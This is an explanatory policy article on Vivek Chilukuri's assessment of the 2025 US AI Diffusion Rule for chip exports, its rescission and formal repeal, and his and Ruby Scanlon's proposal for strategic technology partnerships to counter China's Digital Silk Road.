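# Vivek Chilukuri on the Biden AI Diffusion Rule, its 2025 rescission and what should replace it

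## How the January 2025 rule would have worked

Vivek Chilukuri heads the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which announced his appointment in October 2023 (CNAS, 2023). He came from the office of Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, where he was senior policy adviser for technology and deputy chief of staff, according to his CNAS staff biography, *Vivek Chilukuri*. Earlier he advised the State Department's under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights.

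Chilukuri's argument about AI exports starts from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden presidency. It gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration announced before that date that it would rescind the rule, so companies never had to follow most of its requirements.

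### Why Washington controls AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. A government can count chips and stop them at a border. Model designs and supporting code are harder to control, because developers often publish them and rivals can often reconstruct what is not published. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Its reasons were mostly military (weapons design, battlefield decision-making, signals intelligence), but it was also concerned about mass surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated.

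Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of a few countries. With the Diffusion Rule, BIS turned to large numbers of chips going everywhere else. The most obvious concern was diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Another concern was remote access, in which a customer rents a cluster over the internet and downloads the finished model without smuggling any chips. BIS also considered a very large cluster abroad a risk even under friendly control, because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can instantly copy them anywhere in the world.

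BIS also accepted that overly tight controls would damage American firms, which might need data centres abroad to serve foreign customers and keep their lead. In a fact sheet issued with the rule, the Biden White House said it wanted to keep the most advanced training in the United States and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule was complex largely because it tried to do both.

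### One licence requirement, three groups of countries

Under the rule, anyone sending a controlled chip to any country would have needed a licence from BIS unless an exception applied.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Compute Law Blog gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations a chip performs each second. A chip fell under the worldwide requirement at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance relative to its area was also high enough. The rule's limits are all in TPP. The White House converted them into numbers of "advanced GPUs" without naming a model, but dividing the TPP limits by those numbers gives about 15,800 TPP per chip, close to that of an Nvidia H100. The chip counts below are therefore H100-equivalents.

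A buyer's options then depended on its country's group, or tier. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments already worked to prevent diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served common security interests. The tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies based in these countries could buy unlimited chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

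Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, were at the other end of the scale. BIS would have continued to review applications for them with a presumption of denial.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, so India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies all faced the same rules. A company's treatment depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counted as Chinese, and an Indian company building a large data centre in Germany could not use the exception open to German companies.

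### The routes open to the middle tier

Small orders needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, each calendar year. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not raise it by ordering through several subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter could not ship through a distributor. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

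Larger orders required an ordinary licence application and were subject to the country cap. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100-equivalents. After that it would refuse. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027, and chips imported before 2025 did not count towards it. Each application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, which would have made it harder to reserve a share of the cap on speculation. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances on technology security could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent.

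The remaining routes were for data-centre owners that BIS had vetted in advance, called validated end users. A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in a top-tier country. One approval would have let it build in any country outside the embargoed group. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company that owned a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 of them in Brazil. That is more than Brazil's entire country cap, but none of them would have counted against it.

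A company from any country outside the embargoed group could become a national validated end user, but it needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit in each country rose in steps from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (40,000 H100-equivalents) to 5.064 billion in 2027 (320,000). Several such operators could work in one country, each with its own limit. BIS chose the schedule to keep each operator about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require.

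Both kinds of operator had to meet demanding security conditions, which are set out in the copy of the regulatory text in AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Data centres had to match the security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with a yearly outside audit. Server areas could have no windows. Owners had to screen staff for past work with the Chinese state, remove any dependence on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, and account to BIS twice a year for every controlled chip. A national applicant also had to show it could verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. The text is inconsistent about the host government's role. One passage allows Washington to seek assurances from that government before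 it approves a national validated end user, while another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. This difference would have decided whether a company in a country with poor relations with Washington could qualify.

### Three orders in one country

Suppose three buyers in a middle-tier country place orders, and none has validated status yet. A university hospital wants 1,000 H100-equivalents, a telecoms company 20,000 and a data-centre developer 100,000.

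| Order (H100-equivalents) | In TPP | Route | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8 million | Small-order exception, no licence | No |
| 20,000 | 316 million | Licence, with approval presumed | Yes, 40 per cent of it |
| 100,000 | 1.58 billion | National validated end user | No |

The hospital could buy another 700 chips that year, and its allowance would reset the following January. Its supplier would have to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (roughly 200 chips).

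Once BIS had licensed the telecoms company's order, the country's other licensed buyers would have about 30,000 H100-equivalents to share until the end of 2027. A second order of the same size would fit, but BIS would refuse a third unless the country's government had negotiated a higher cap. The company had a reason to seek validated status itself, because chips sent to validated end users fall outside the cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

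An ordinary licence would have been useless to the developer because its order was twice the size of the whole cap. With national validated status, it could have taken the chips in stages, up to 60,000 by the end of June 2025, 80,000 by the end of September and 100,000 in the last quarter. If it failed the security review, it would have had to rent capacity from a foreign cloud company with universal status. Under the 7 per cent limit, that company would have needed more than 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide before it could put 100,000 in one middle-tier country.

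### A fixed cap and faster chips

Because the cap is in TPP, the number of chips it allows depends on how powerful each one is:

chips allowed = 790,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

Each country's cap would have allowed 50,000 chips rated at 15,800 TPP, such as the H100. It would have allowed only 25,000 chips twice as powerful, or 12,500 four times as powerful. The small-order exception would have shrunk in the same way, from 1,700 chips to 850 and then 425. Retired chips would have stopped counting toward the cap, but a country that scrapped 10,000 H100s would have freed enough room for only 5,000 chips with double the performance.

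The country keeps the same computing power, since 12,500 of the faster chips do the same work as 50,000 of the old ones, but it falls behind everyone else. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the computing power behind their largest models by several multiples each year. It built that growth into the allowance for national validated end users, which was to rise eightfold by 2027, but left the country cap flat. A cap on the number of chips would have had the opposite defect, because each doubling in performance would have doubled the computing power a country could hold without any decision in Washington. BIS planned to review the allocations annually for the years after 2027.

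### The control on model weights

Controls on chips do not restrict the transfer of a finished model, which fits on ordinary storage devices. The rule therefore also required a licence for the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) if training had taken 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Training a simple network takes about six operations per parameter for each item of data, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion items (fragments of words, for a language model) would need just over 10^26 operations.

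The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated computation as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do and left room to adopt a better measure later. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights from smaller models were already stored on servers around the world, and because government experts expected the next generation to make it markedly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. A middle-tier country that gathered its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s in one place would still have had the hardware to train a model above the threshold, since at 40 per cent of their peak speed the chips would pass 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS said that the cap would let such countries develop any model short of the frontier, which makes sense only if the frontier was going to move well past 10^26 by 2027, as BIS expected.

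Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer who trained an open model further also stayed exempt, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The reference amount was the computation needed to match the best open model. Closed weights trained with less than that amount needed no licence either, because there would be little reason to steal them when comparable weights could be downloaded. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

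The rule's treatment of closed weights above the line depended on where they were stored and where the company was based. A company headquartered in the top tier could store them there, or in any country outside the embargoed group if the facility met the main security standards. These standards included dedicated machines and limits on how fast data could leave them, so that an intruder could not copy the weights unnoticed. A license application from a middle-tier company faced a presumption of denial. The license requirement also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US controls.

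The same threshold applied to remote access. Validated end users could not rent out their chips to train a model above the threshold for a middle-tier company, and top-tier buyers had to promise not to do so. A cloud provider in the United States that trained such a model for a foreign-owned customer had to ask whether the customer meant to export it, and to apply for a licence or warn the customer that it needed one. These limits did not apply to renting chips to run a model, or to access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send queries to a model without holding its weights. A bank in Jakarta could have used the most capable American model without a licence, as long as the weights stayed on someone else's servers.

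## The May 2025 rescission and Chilukuri's assessment

On 7 May 2025, eight days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would scrap the Diffusion Rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule", according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. The next day Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, told a hearing that the Biden plan "would have handed over key markets to China", the trade news site MeriTalk reported.

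The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally announced the rescission on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and later a replacement, but gave no date for either.

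BIS backed none of these reasons with figures. The burden would have fallen mainly on large buyers, since small orders needed no licence. The diplomatic complaint is easier to support, since the top tier left out most EU members and several governments had protested.

On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In one, BIS warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain models in Huawei's Ascend line. This warning relied on an existing ban on dealing in goods made or shipped in breach of US export controls. In another, BIS warned of the consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and in the last it advised companies on how to keep diverted chips out of their supply chains. BIS was therefore still worried about diversion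 and remote access, but it relied on warnings and existing law where the Diffusion Rule would have added licences and quantity limits. None of the documents dealt with the theft of model weights.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and BIS described the rescission as "announced" on its website but "initiated" in a PDF dated a day earlier. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a special procedure for striking it down.

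The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun the repeal process, and that the Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process finished. It added that the order to enforcement staff merely told the public how the department meant to use its discretion. The GAO published its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on 12 May 2026. It accepted that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the necessary steps.

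The GAO rejected the argument about discretion. Commerce had stopped enforcing the whole rule for everyone, with no draft, comment period or further decision to come, and had in effect suspended duties and rights that the regulations still contained. Commerce had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling the policy an internal matter. The GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the announcement to Congress before the policy could take effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce had not done so and had not indicated whether it would.

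The Diffusion Rule was thus still law, but the government had publicly said that its staff would not enforce it. An exporter that sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish company without a licence would still have broken the rule. In principle, the government could have reversed this policy by giving enforcement staff a new instruction, without issuing a new regulation.

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) notes. In February 2026, BIS sent the AI Action Plan final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it in March.

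The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. The interim rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and introduced new controls on data centres abroad. BIS stated in it that the Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule also removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions.

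BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: a licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the repeal is already in force.

### The argument over the caps

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other countries. Much of the dispute in early 2025 was about how much control to give up to promote American products. Microsoft wanted the administration to drop the caps and keep the security standards for data centres. An analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicted that buyers who could not get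 enough American chips would turn to suppliers elsewhere.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the rule kept and strengthened. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025, objected that the small-order exception would let a middle-tier buyer acquire about $40 million worth of chips without review. The company asked for a lower limit and more money for enforcement. It also suggested letting middle-tier countries obtain more chips, or move up a tier, if they had strong security and export controls. It wanted Washington to require an agreement between governments before American companies supplied more than 50,000 chips to data centres in countries with a high risk of smuggling.

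Anthropic also opposed any pause while the administration revised the rule, because Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile chips. Its best evidence was Chinese orders for the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that China could still buy until Washington restricted it in April 2025. Before the restriction, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, more than the million that Nvidia shipped to China in all of 2024. The orders show that Chinese buyers rush to beat a deadline when they can buy openly, but they are weaker evidence of how much more those buyers could have smuggled through third countries.

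Brookings and Anthropic disagreed about whether foreign buyers had alternatives to U.S. chips. Anthropic thought they had few good ones. By its figures, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about a fifth of the earlier 910B chips came off the production line free of defects.

The first figure matters less for a company in a country that has used up its cap, because the company can't buy more Nvidia chips and an inefficient chip is better than none. The second figure is more relevant, because Huawei could win these customers only if it had chips left over after supplying China. In April 2025 that looked unlikely. But many countries would not have reached their three-year cap until 2027, which would have given Huawei two more years to improve, so the Brookings prediction was more plausible for 2027 than for 2025.

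CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), dated the same day as Anthropic's comment, took a position between Microsoft's and Anthropic's. It endorsed the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. However, it proposed keeping "cap-like restrictions" only on countries that might overtake the United States in AI, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. India and Brazil would presumably have escaped the caps under that test. Small shipments to any country would stay easy.

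They also wanted to keep the control on model weights, mainly as a check on remote access, because a foreign customer that trained a leading model on rented chips would still need a licence to export the weights. If the administration dropped this control, the researchers suggested making customer checks a condition of chip licences, requiring cloud providers to identify anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading model. These checks would take place before training began, but their success would depend on cloud providers identifying the customers behind shell companies.

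CNAS takes no institutional positions and published a summary of the comment without authors' names, so these proposals cannot be credited to Chilukuri. He does not appear to have published a detailed verdict on the caps or the control on weights. He was a named author of a broader CNAS submission that March, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), which recommended better chip controls against adversaries and a comprehensive strategy for promoting American AI abroad.

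### Chilukuri on the rule and its removal

Chilukuri had doubts about relying on chip controls well before the Diffusion Rule. When BIS tightened its restrictions on China in October 2023, he argued in comments published by CNAS (2023) that America could not keep China from getting advanced chips, just as it could not have kept North Korea from getting a nuclear weapon. It could only slow China down and try to keep its lead, he said. He called this "necessary but insufficient" and wanted Washington to put at least as much effort into American industry. At that stage he proposed only domestic measures: faster factory construction, immigration reform and support for chip research.

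By February 2025, Chilukuri was also considering the rule's effects abroad. In *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, an article for TIME, he and his CNAS colleagues Egan and Scharre called the Diffusion Rule "a strong first step" and urged Trump to build on it. They objected that its emphasis on export controls made it look mainly restrictive, which created openings for China. They gave the example of India, which BIS had left out of the top tier although Washington needed its help against Chinese technological influence.

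They did not want to remove all restrictions either. American companies short of electricity and capital were looking to build in the Gulf, and the three authors feared that the most advanced models would end up beyond US control and be easier for China to steal. However, they made the rule sound looser than it was. They wrote that American companies could obtain unlimited chips for use overseas if they met the security standards and kept half their computing power at home, but left out the limits on how much of their computing power companies could place outside the top tier.

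Chilukuri returned to the subject in June, after the administration had abandoned the rule, in a Foreign Policy article excerpted in CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). He quoted David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, as saying that the rule held back the spread of American technology "all over the world". Whether or not Sacks was right, Chilukuri wanted the administration to "raise its sights from merely proposing a 'simpler' rule", because other countries also wanted American applications, data centres, cloud services and satellites. He wrote that the administration's disruption was an opportunity to develop a new approach, whatever one thought of the administration itself.

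This objection differs from that of BIS, which thought the rule too complicated and too hard on partners. A simpler rule could fix both problems and still govern only who may buy which chips. A government with permission to import 50,000 chips would still need money, a power supply, a cloud operator and something useful to run, and a Chinese company might offer all of these together.

Chilukuri's fullest account of where the rule fits came in October, in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a study of China's effort to extend its influence by supplying digital infrastructure abroad. Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) grouped the rule with the Clean Network, a programme from Trump's first term that pressed other countries to keep Chinese suppliers out of their telecoms networks. They saw both as attempts at a "standards-based model", in which partners gain access to trusted technology by meeting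 set conditions. They credited the rule with "clear, broadly consistent criteria" and suggested that Washington use similar criteria for wider technology partnerships.

That praise fits the rule's conditions for data-centre operators better than its sorting of countries. An operator in India could read the security requirements and work out what it had to change. The Indian government had much less guidance, because BIS based the list of 18 partners on its judgement of each country. Even the criteria for operators were not always clear, because the rule was inconsistent about the host government's role.

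Chilukuri and Scanlon called American and allied efforts of this period "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". The phrase covers the Diffusion Rule as well as a new State Department bureau for digital policy, several investment funds, and changes to foreign assistance by the European Union, Japan and Australia. They advised, as Chilukuri did in June, that the rule's successor offer access to advanced technologies in general, as well as chips.

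They also argued that Washington could not credibly ask emerging economies to avoid dependence on Beijing while exploiting its own leverage through "rapidly shifting tariff and export control policies". The rescission is an obvious example, though they did not cite it. BIS published a rule in January, announced its rescission in May and still had no replacement in October. Chilukuri had made a related point in July in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the administration's AI plan. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and that talk of American "dominance" was hard to reconcile with asking them to build on American technology.

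Chilukuri's position shifted during the year. In February he and his co-authors had recommended "bespoke deals" adapted to each partner's needs and level of risk, and by October he was praising consistent criteria. The two are compatible if every country has to meet the same basic conditions and only what each is offered varies. The rescission made it easier for the administration to bargain country by country, but it abandoned the common criteria before any company had used them.

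## What Chilukuri proposed in its place

By mid-2025 Chilukuri wanted the Diffusion Rule's replacement to cover American technology in general. In the June article that CNAS excerpted, he called for "a new model of technology statecraft", which means using finance, diplomacy, standards and export rules to influence which technology other countries adopt. He and Ruby Scanlon, a research associate at CNAS, gave the details in their October study of the Digital Silk Road.

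Chilukuri and Scanlon drew on 18 months of research and more than 40 interviews with experts. They visited Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, where they spoke to officials, academics, start-ups, telecoms companies and multinational technology firms. Such interviews can explain why a ministry bought from Huawei, but they are weaker evidence of how many ministries would have chosen American suppliers if they had made a better offer. The four countries were also chosen for their strategic importance, so they may not resemble the rest.

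### The lesson of 5G

Chilukuri and Scanlon found that Beijing rarely directed its companies' foreign technology sales, but supported them at almost every stage, from subsidies at home to loans for buyers abroad. By their figures, Chinese export credit agencies provided $39 billion, about 14 times what their American counterparts provided in 2022. Companies such as Huawei and Alibaba sold equipment, software, finance and maintenance as a single package. A business owner in Jakarta told them that China lets local partners "press the easy button", whereas a similar American package would mean dealing with several companies and agencies, each with its own rules and timetable.

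The packages were not always good value. Brazilian industry experts described towns that had signed up for Chinese digital projects they could not afford to keep running. The suppliers usually kept the basic price the same and added services.

Mobile networks were China's greatest success. Huawei reportedly received $75 billion in state support between 2008 and 2018, and Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE at times bid at least 30 per cent below Western competitors. The United States had no company that could build a whole 5G network, so it could only urge other countries to buy from Nokia or Ericsson, usually at a higher price. Wealthy allies gave in to American pressure, but by 2025 only 17 countries had fully banned Huawei or ZTE from their 5G networks. The two companies responded to restrictions in rich countries by trying to sell more in poorer ones.

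Chilukuri and Scanlon concluded that market forces alone would not get American and allied technology adopted abroad. They wanted Washington to help American companies win early contracts, because a telecoms network can tie a country to its supplier for a decade or more. They didn't want Washington to copy Beijing's state-led approach.

The comparison with 5G fits cloud services and AI models better than it fits chips. In 2025 American companies had the best chips, and Huawei had few to spare for export. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then retracted the announcement. Competition in cloud services and AI models was much closer. Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charged 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones, according to *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Lu and Winter-Levy (2025). A health ministry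 that wants a chatbot in a local language may not need the world's best model. This supports Chilukuri's view that a chip rule covers too little of what other countries buy.

### A partnership that governments could request

Chilukuri and Scanlon proposed letting foreign governments request a "strategic technology partnership" with the United States. Washington would first publish its conditions, which they suggested should include strong protection for intellectual property, good cybersecurity, and divestment from digital infrastructure and surveillance technology linked to China. A partner might also have to promise to buy American goods and services, or even to invest in the United States.

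A government that met the conditions would get faster approvals and support from the US agencies that finance projects abroad. It would also get more trade missions, research collaboration and exchanges of skilled people, and the technology offered would match its needs. American companies would be free to stay out. To encourage them to join, Washington could put trusted firms on an approved list and give those firms preference in bidding.

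Among these conditions, cybersecurity rules suit a published standard better than promises to buy American goods. A ministry can compare its rules with a written list and see what is missing, but Washington can always ask for a bigger purchase. Purchase conditions would therefore bring back the country-by-country bargaining that published criteria are supposed to limit.

Indonesia is an example of how the proposal differs from the tiers. The Diffusion Rule put it in the middle tier, with a country cap. In a case study of Indonesia published in March 2025, while the rule was still due to take effect, Chilukuri and Scanlon made recommendations that worked within the tier system. They wanted Washington to ease Indonesian concerns about the rule, help American and Indonesian companies become validated end users, and set out clear steps for Indonesia to reach the top tier.

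The rule would have placed most of the burden on companies. An Indonesian data-centre operator seeking validated status would have had to end its own dependence on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, but the country's telephone networks could have stayed as they were. The October proposal would apply the divestment condition to the government. That is a much bigger demand, because Huawei and similar companies supplied the hardware for Indonesia's land networks and undersea cables. The Indonesian government has also long preferred China for investment and the United States for security, and has tried to avoid choosing between them.

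In return, Indonesia could expect finance, research links and training that the Diffusion Rule did not offer, but it would not know how many chips it could buy.

### Money and diplomats

The partnership would achieve little without funding. Chilukuri and Scanlon's first choice was for Congress to create a US Partnership Agency by merging several existing bodies. The main ones were the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in private projects in developing countries, the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which finances purchases of American exports, and the Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies and pilot projects. At the time, three parts of the government could fund a feasibility study for the same data centre. Chilukuri and Scanlon warned against using a merger as an excuse to cut budgets.

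They wanted Congress to reform the DFC and EXIM if it preferred to keep the agencies separate. They also asked for a larger Countering PRC Influence Fund, which the State Department uses to pay for projects that compete with China's.

| Measure | Position before the proposal | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| DFC lending limit | $60 billion | $240 billion |
| Share of EXIM support reserved for countering China and promoting advanced technology | At least 20 per cent | At least 50 per cent |
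| EXIM's limit on defaults across its loans | 2 per cent | At least 4 per cent |
| Countering PRC Influence Fund | $400 million in fiscal year 2024 | At least $1 billion |

EXIM's rules on American content also suited modern technology poorly, because its parts often come from many countries. To qualify for EXIM's programme to counter China, an export had to be at least 51 per cent American-made, while competing agencies abroad required 20 to 30 per cent domestic content. Chilukuri and Scanlon suggested counting allied content too. They also wanted a higher limit on loan defaults, because the existing one discouraged lending for new technologies. Taxpayers would bear more losses as a result, and some of the failures would probably be embarrassing.

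They also proposed a pilot group of Foreign Technology Officers, diplomats with extensive technical training whom the State Department would send to priority countries. At the time, economic officers covered technology along with trade, energy and the environment. The DFC had four officers for all of Asia, and the Commercial Service, which helps American companies sell abroad, had about 225 people posted overseas. They cited an estimate that China had more than 140 science and technology diplomats.

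Congress would have to approve most of the new money, but in July 2025 it took back $850 million from a fund for Open RAN, which lets mobile networks combine equipment from several suppliers. The US government had promoted Open RAN as an alternative to Huawei. The administration had already closed the US Agency for International Development, which used to assess the digital needs of developing countries. Chilukuri and Scanlon wanted the government to revive those assessments and focus the American AI Exports Program on key emerging markets. Without new funds, the partnership would mostly offer faster access to agencies that already had too little to lend.

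### Why trust matters

A government that moves its records to an American cloud company will find it expensive to leave, so it first needs some confidence that Washington will not suddenly restrict the service or use the country's dependence to win a trade dispute. Chilukuri and Scanlon argued that abrupt changes in tariffs and export controls weaken that confidence. They blamed both administrations, and said the Diffusion Rule and other Biden-era restrictions had raised doubts abroad about the United States as a long-term technology partner.

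In a case study published in July 2025, Chilukuri and Scanlon wrote that Beijing was using the backlash against American tariffs to present itself as the more reliable partner. Kenyan President William Ruto had visited China that April, when the two countries announced nearly $1 billion in new investments in Kenya. The visit is suggestive, but it does not show that the tariffs changed Kenya's choice, because earlier Kenyan presidents had also sought Chinese money and Huawei had worked in the country since 1998.

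Costa Rica provides stronger evidence. Huawei had largely built the country's 3G and 4G networks. After ransomware attacks in 2022, the Biden administration gave $25 million for a cybersecurity centre, followed by a $300 million credit for the state telecoms company to replace its Huawei equipment. In August 2023 the Costa Rican president signed a decree that effectively barred Huawei from the country's 5G auction. Costa Rica had done much of what a partnership would require, but the second Trump administration then suspended foreign aid and reorganised the State Department, which slowed the money and caused frustration in San José.

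Chilukuri and Scanlon did not propose any limit on Washington's freedom to change its policy, such as a notice period before new restrictions or protection for contracts already signed. Some limit of this kind is needed. Lu and Winter-Levy count Washington's ability to restrict access when necessary as an advantage of American cloud services, but a partner government would see it as a reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve.

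### Chips, diversion and divestment

The October proposal does not say how many chips a partner could have, although that was among the most disputed parts of the Diffusion Rule. Faster approvals would give governments an answer sooner, but officials would still need a policy on when to say yes. Chilukuri and Scanlon described a deal announced in May 2025 that could bring hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Humain, Saudi Arabia's new AI company, but they did not say how many would be too many. They assumed that the administration would also write a new chip rule, so they did not intend the partnership to settle the question alone.

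It also has no specific mechanism against diversion or remote access. Good cybersecurity can stop a thief from copying a model, but it won't help BIS find out whether a distributor has resold its servers or a Chinese company is renting them through a shell company. The Diffusion Rule tried to address these problems with twice-yearly chip counts and limits on renting to outsiders.

Another difficulty is that a partnership would bind only the governments that joined, and smugglers could operate from other countries. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Washington had already had this problem with controls on selected regions. BIS restricted chip exports to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling later appeared in Southeast Asia. The researchers expected new controls there to move it again, perhaps to India or Latin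 America.

Divestment is the hardest condition to explain to a potential partner. Some officials told Chilukuri and Scanlon in interviews, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Others suspected that Washington's warnings were meant to protect its own access to the world's data. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance strengthened that suspicion. A government that thinks this way has no reason to remove working equipment unless it gets something in return.

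Access to chips might be enough for a rich country or company. The Biden administration helped broker an agreement that gave the Emirati AI company G42 access to Nvidia chips and Microsoft's cooperation but barred it from using Huawei equipment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A poorer country would probably need money as well. Costa Rica has about five million people, and Indonesia has roughly 55 times as many. A credit of the same size per person as Costa Rica's would come to more than $16 billion in Indonesia, over a quarter of the DFC's $60 billion limit. Network costs do not rise exactly with population, but the comparison helps explain why the authors wanted a larger limit.

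Chilukuri and Scanlon wanted American embassies to find out when Chinese-built networks would need replacing and to prepare alternatives. A country could then divest more cheaply by switching suppliers at the end of the equipment's life instead of scrapping it early. But they did not say whether a promise to switch later would satisfy the divestment condition, or whether a partner would have to remove its Chinese equipment first.

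They also left unclear how much equipment the condition covered. In São Paulo they visited a surveillance company whose cameras combined Chinese hardware with American chips and AI software. Elsewhere in the study they called reversing the spread of all Chinese technology unrealistic and undesirable, which suggests they had limited divestment in mind.

Lu and Winter-Levy warned more explicitly that if Washington refused to accept any Chinese technology in partner countries, it might have to settle for small states such as Costa Rica and Uruguay and give up on Indonesia or Nigeria. They proposed asking partners to cooperate on export controls, meet security standards for data centres, and remove Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems only. Indonesia could accept those terms without rebuilding its telephone network, and the first two bear more directly on the safety of American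 chips than full divestment would.

### Carnegie's case for keeping the tiers

The Carnegie Endowment researchers thought Washington should repair the Diffusion Rule's country groups. In May 2025 they compared this option with an American monopoly on advanced chips, repeal without a replacement, and separate deals with each country. They preferred revising the groups because the alternatives would shut American companies out of foreign markets, leave smuggling largely unchecked, or overwhelm the officials responsible.

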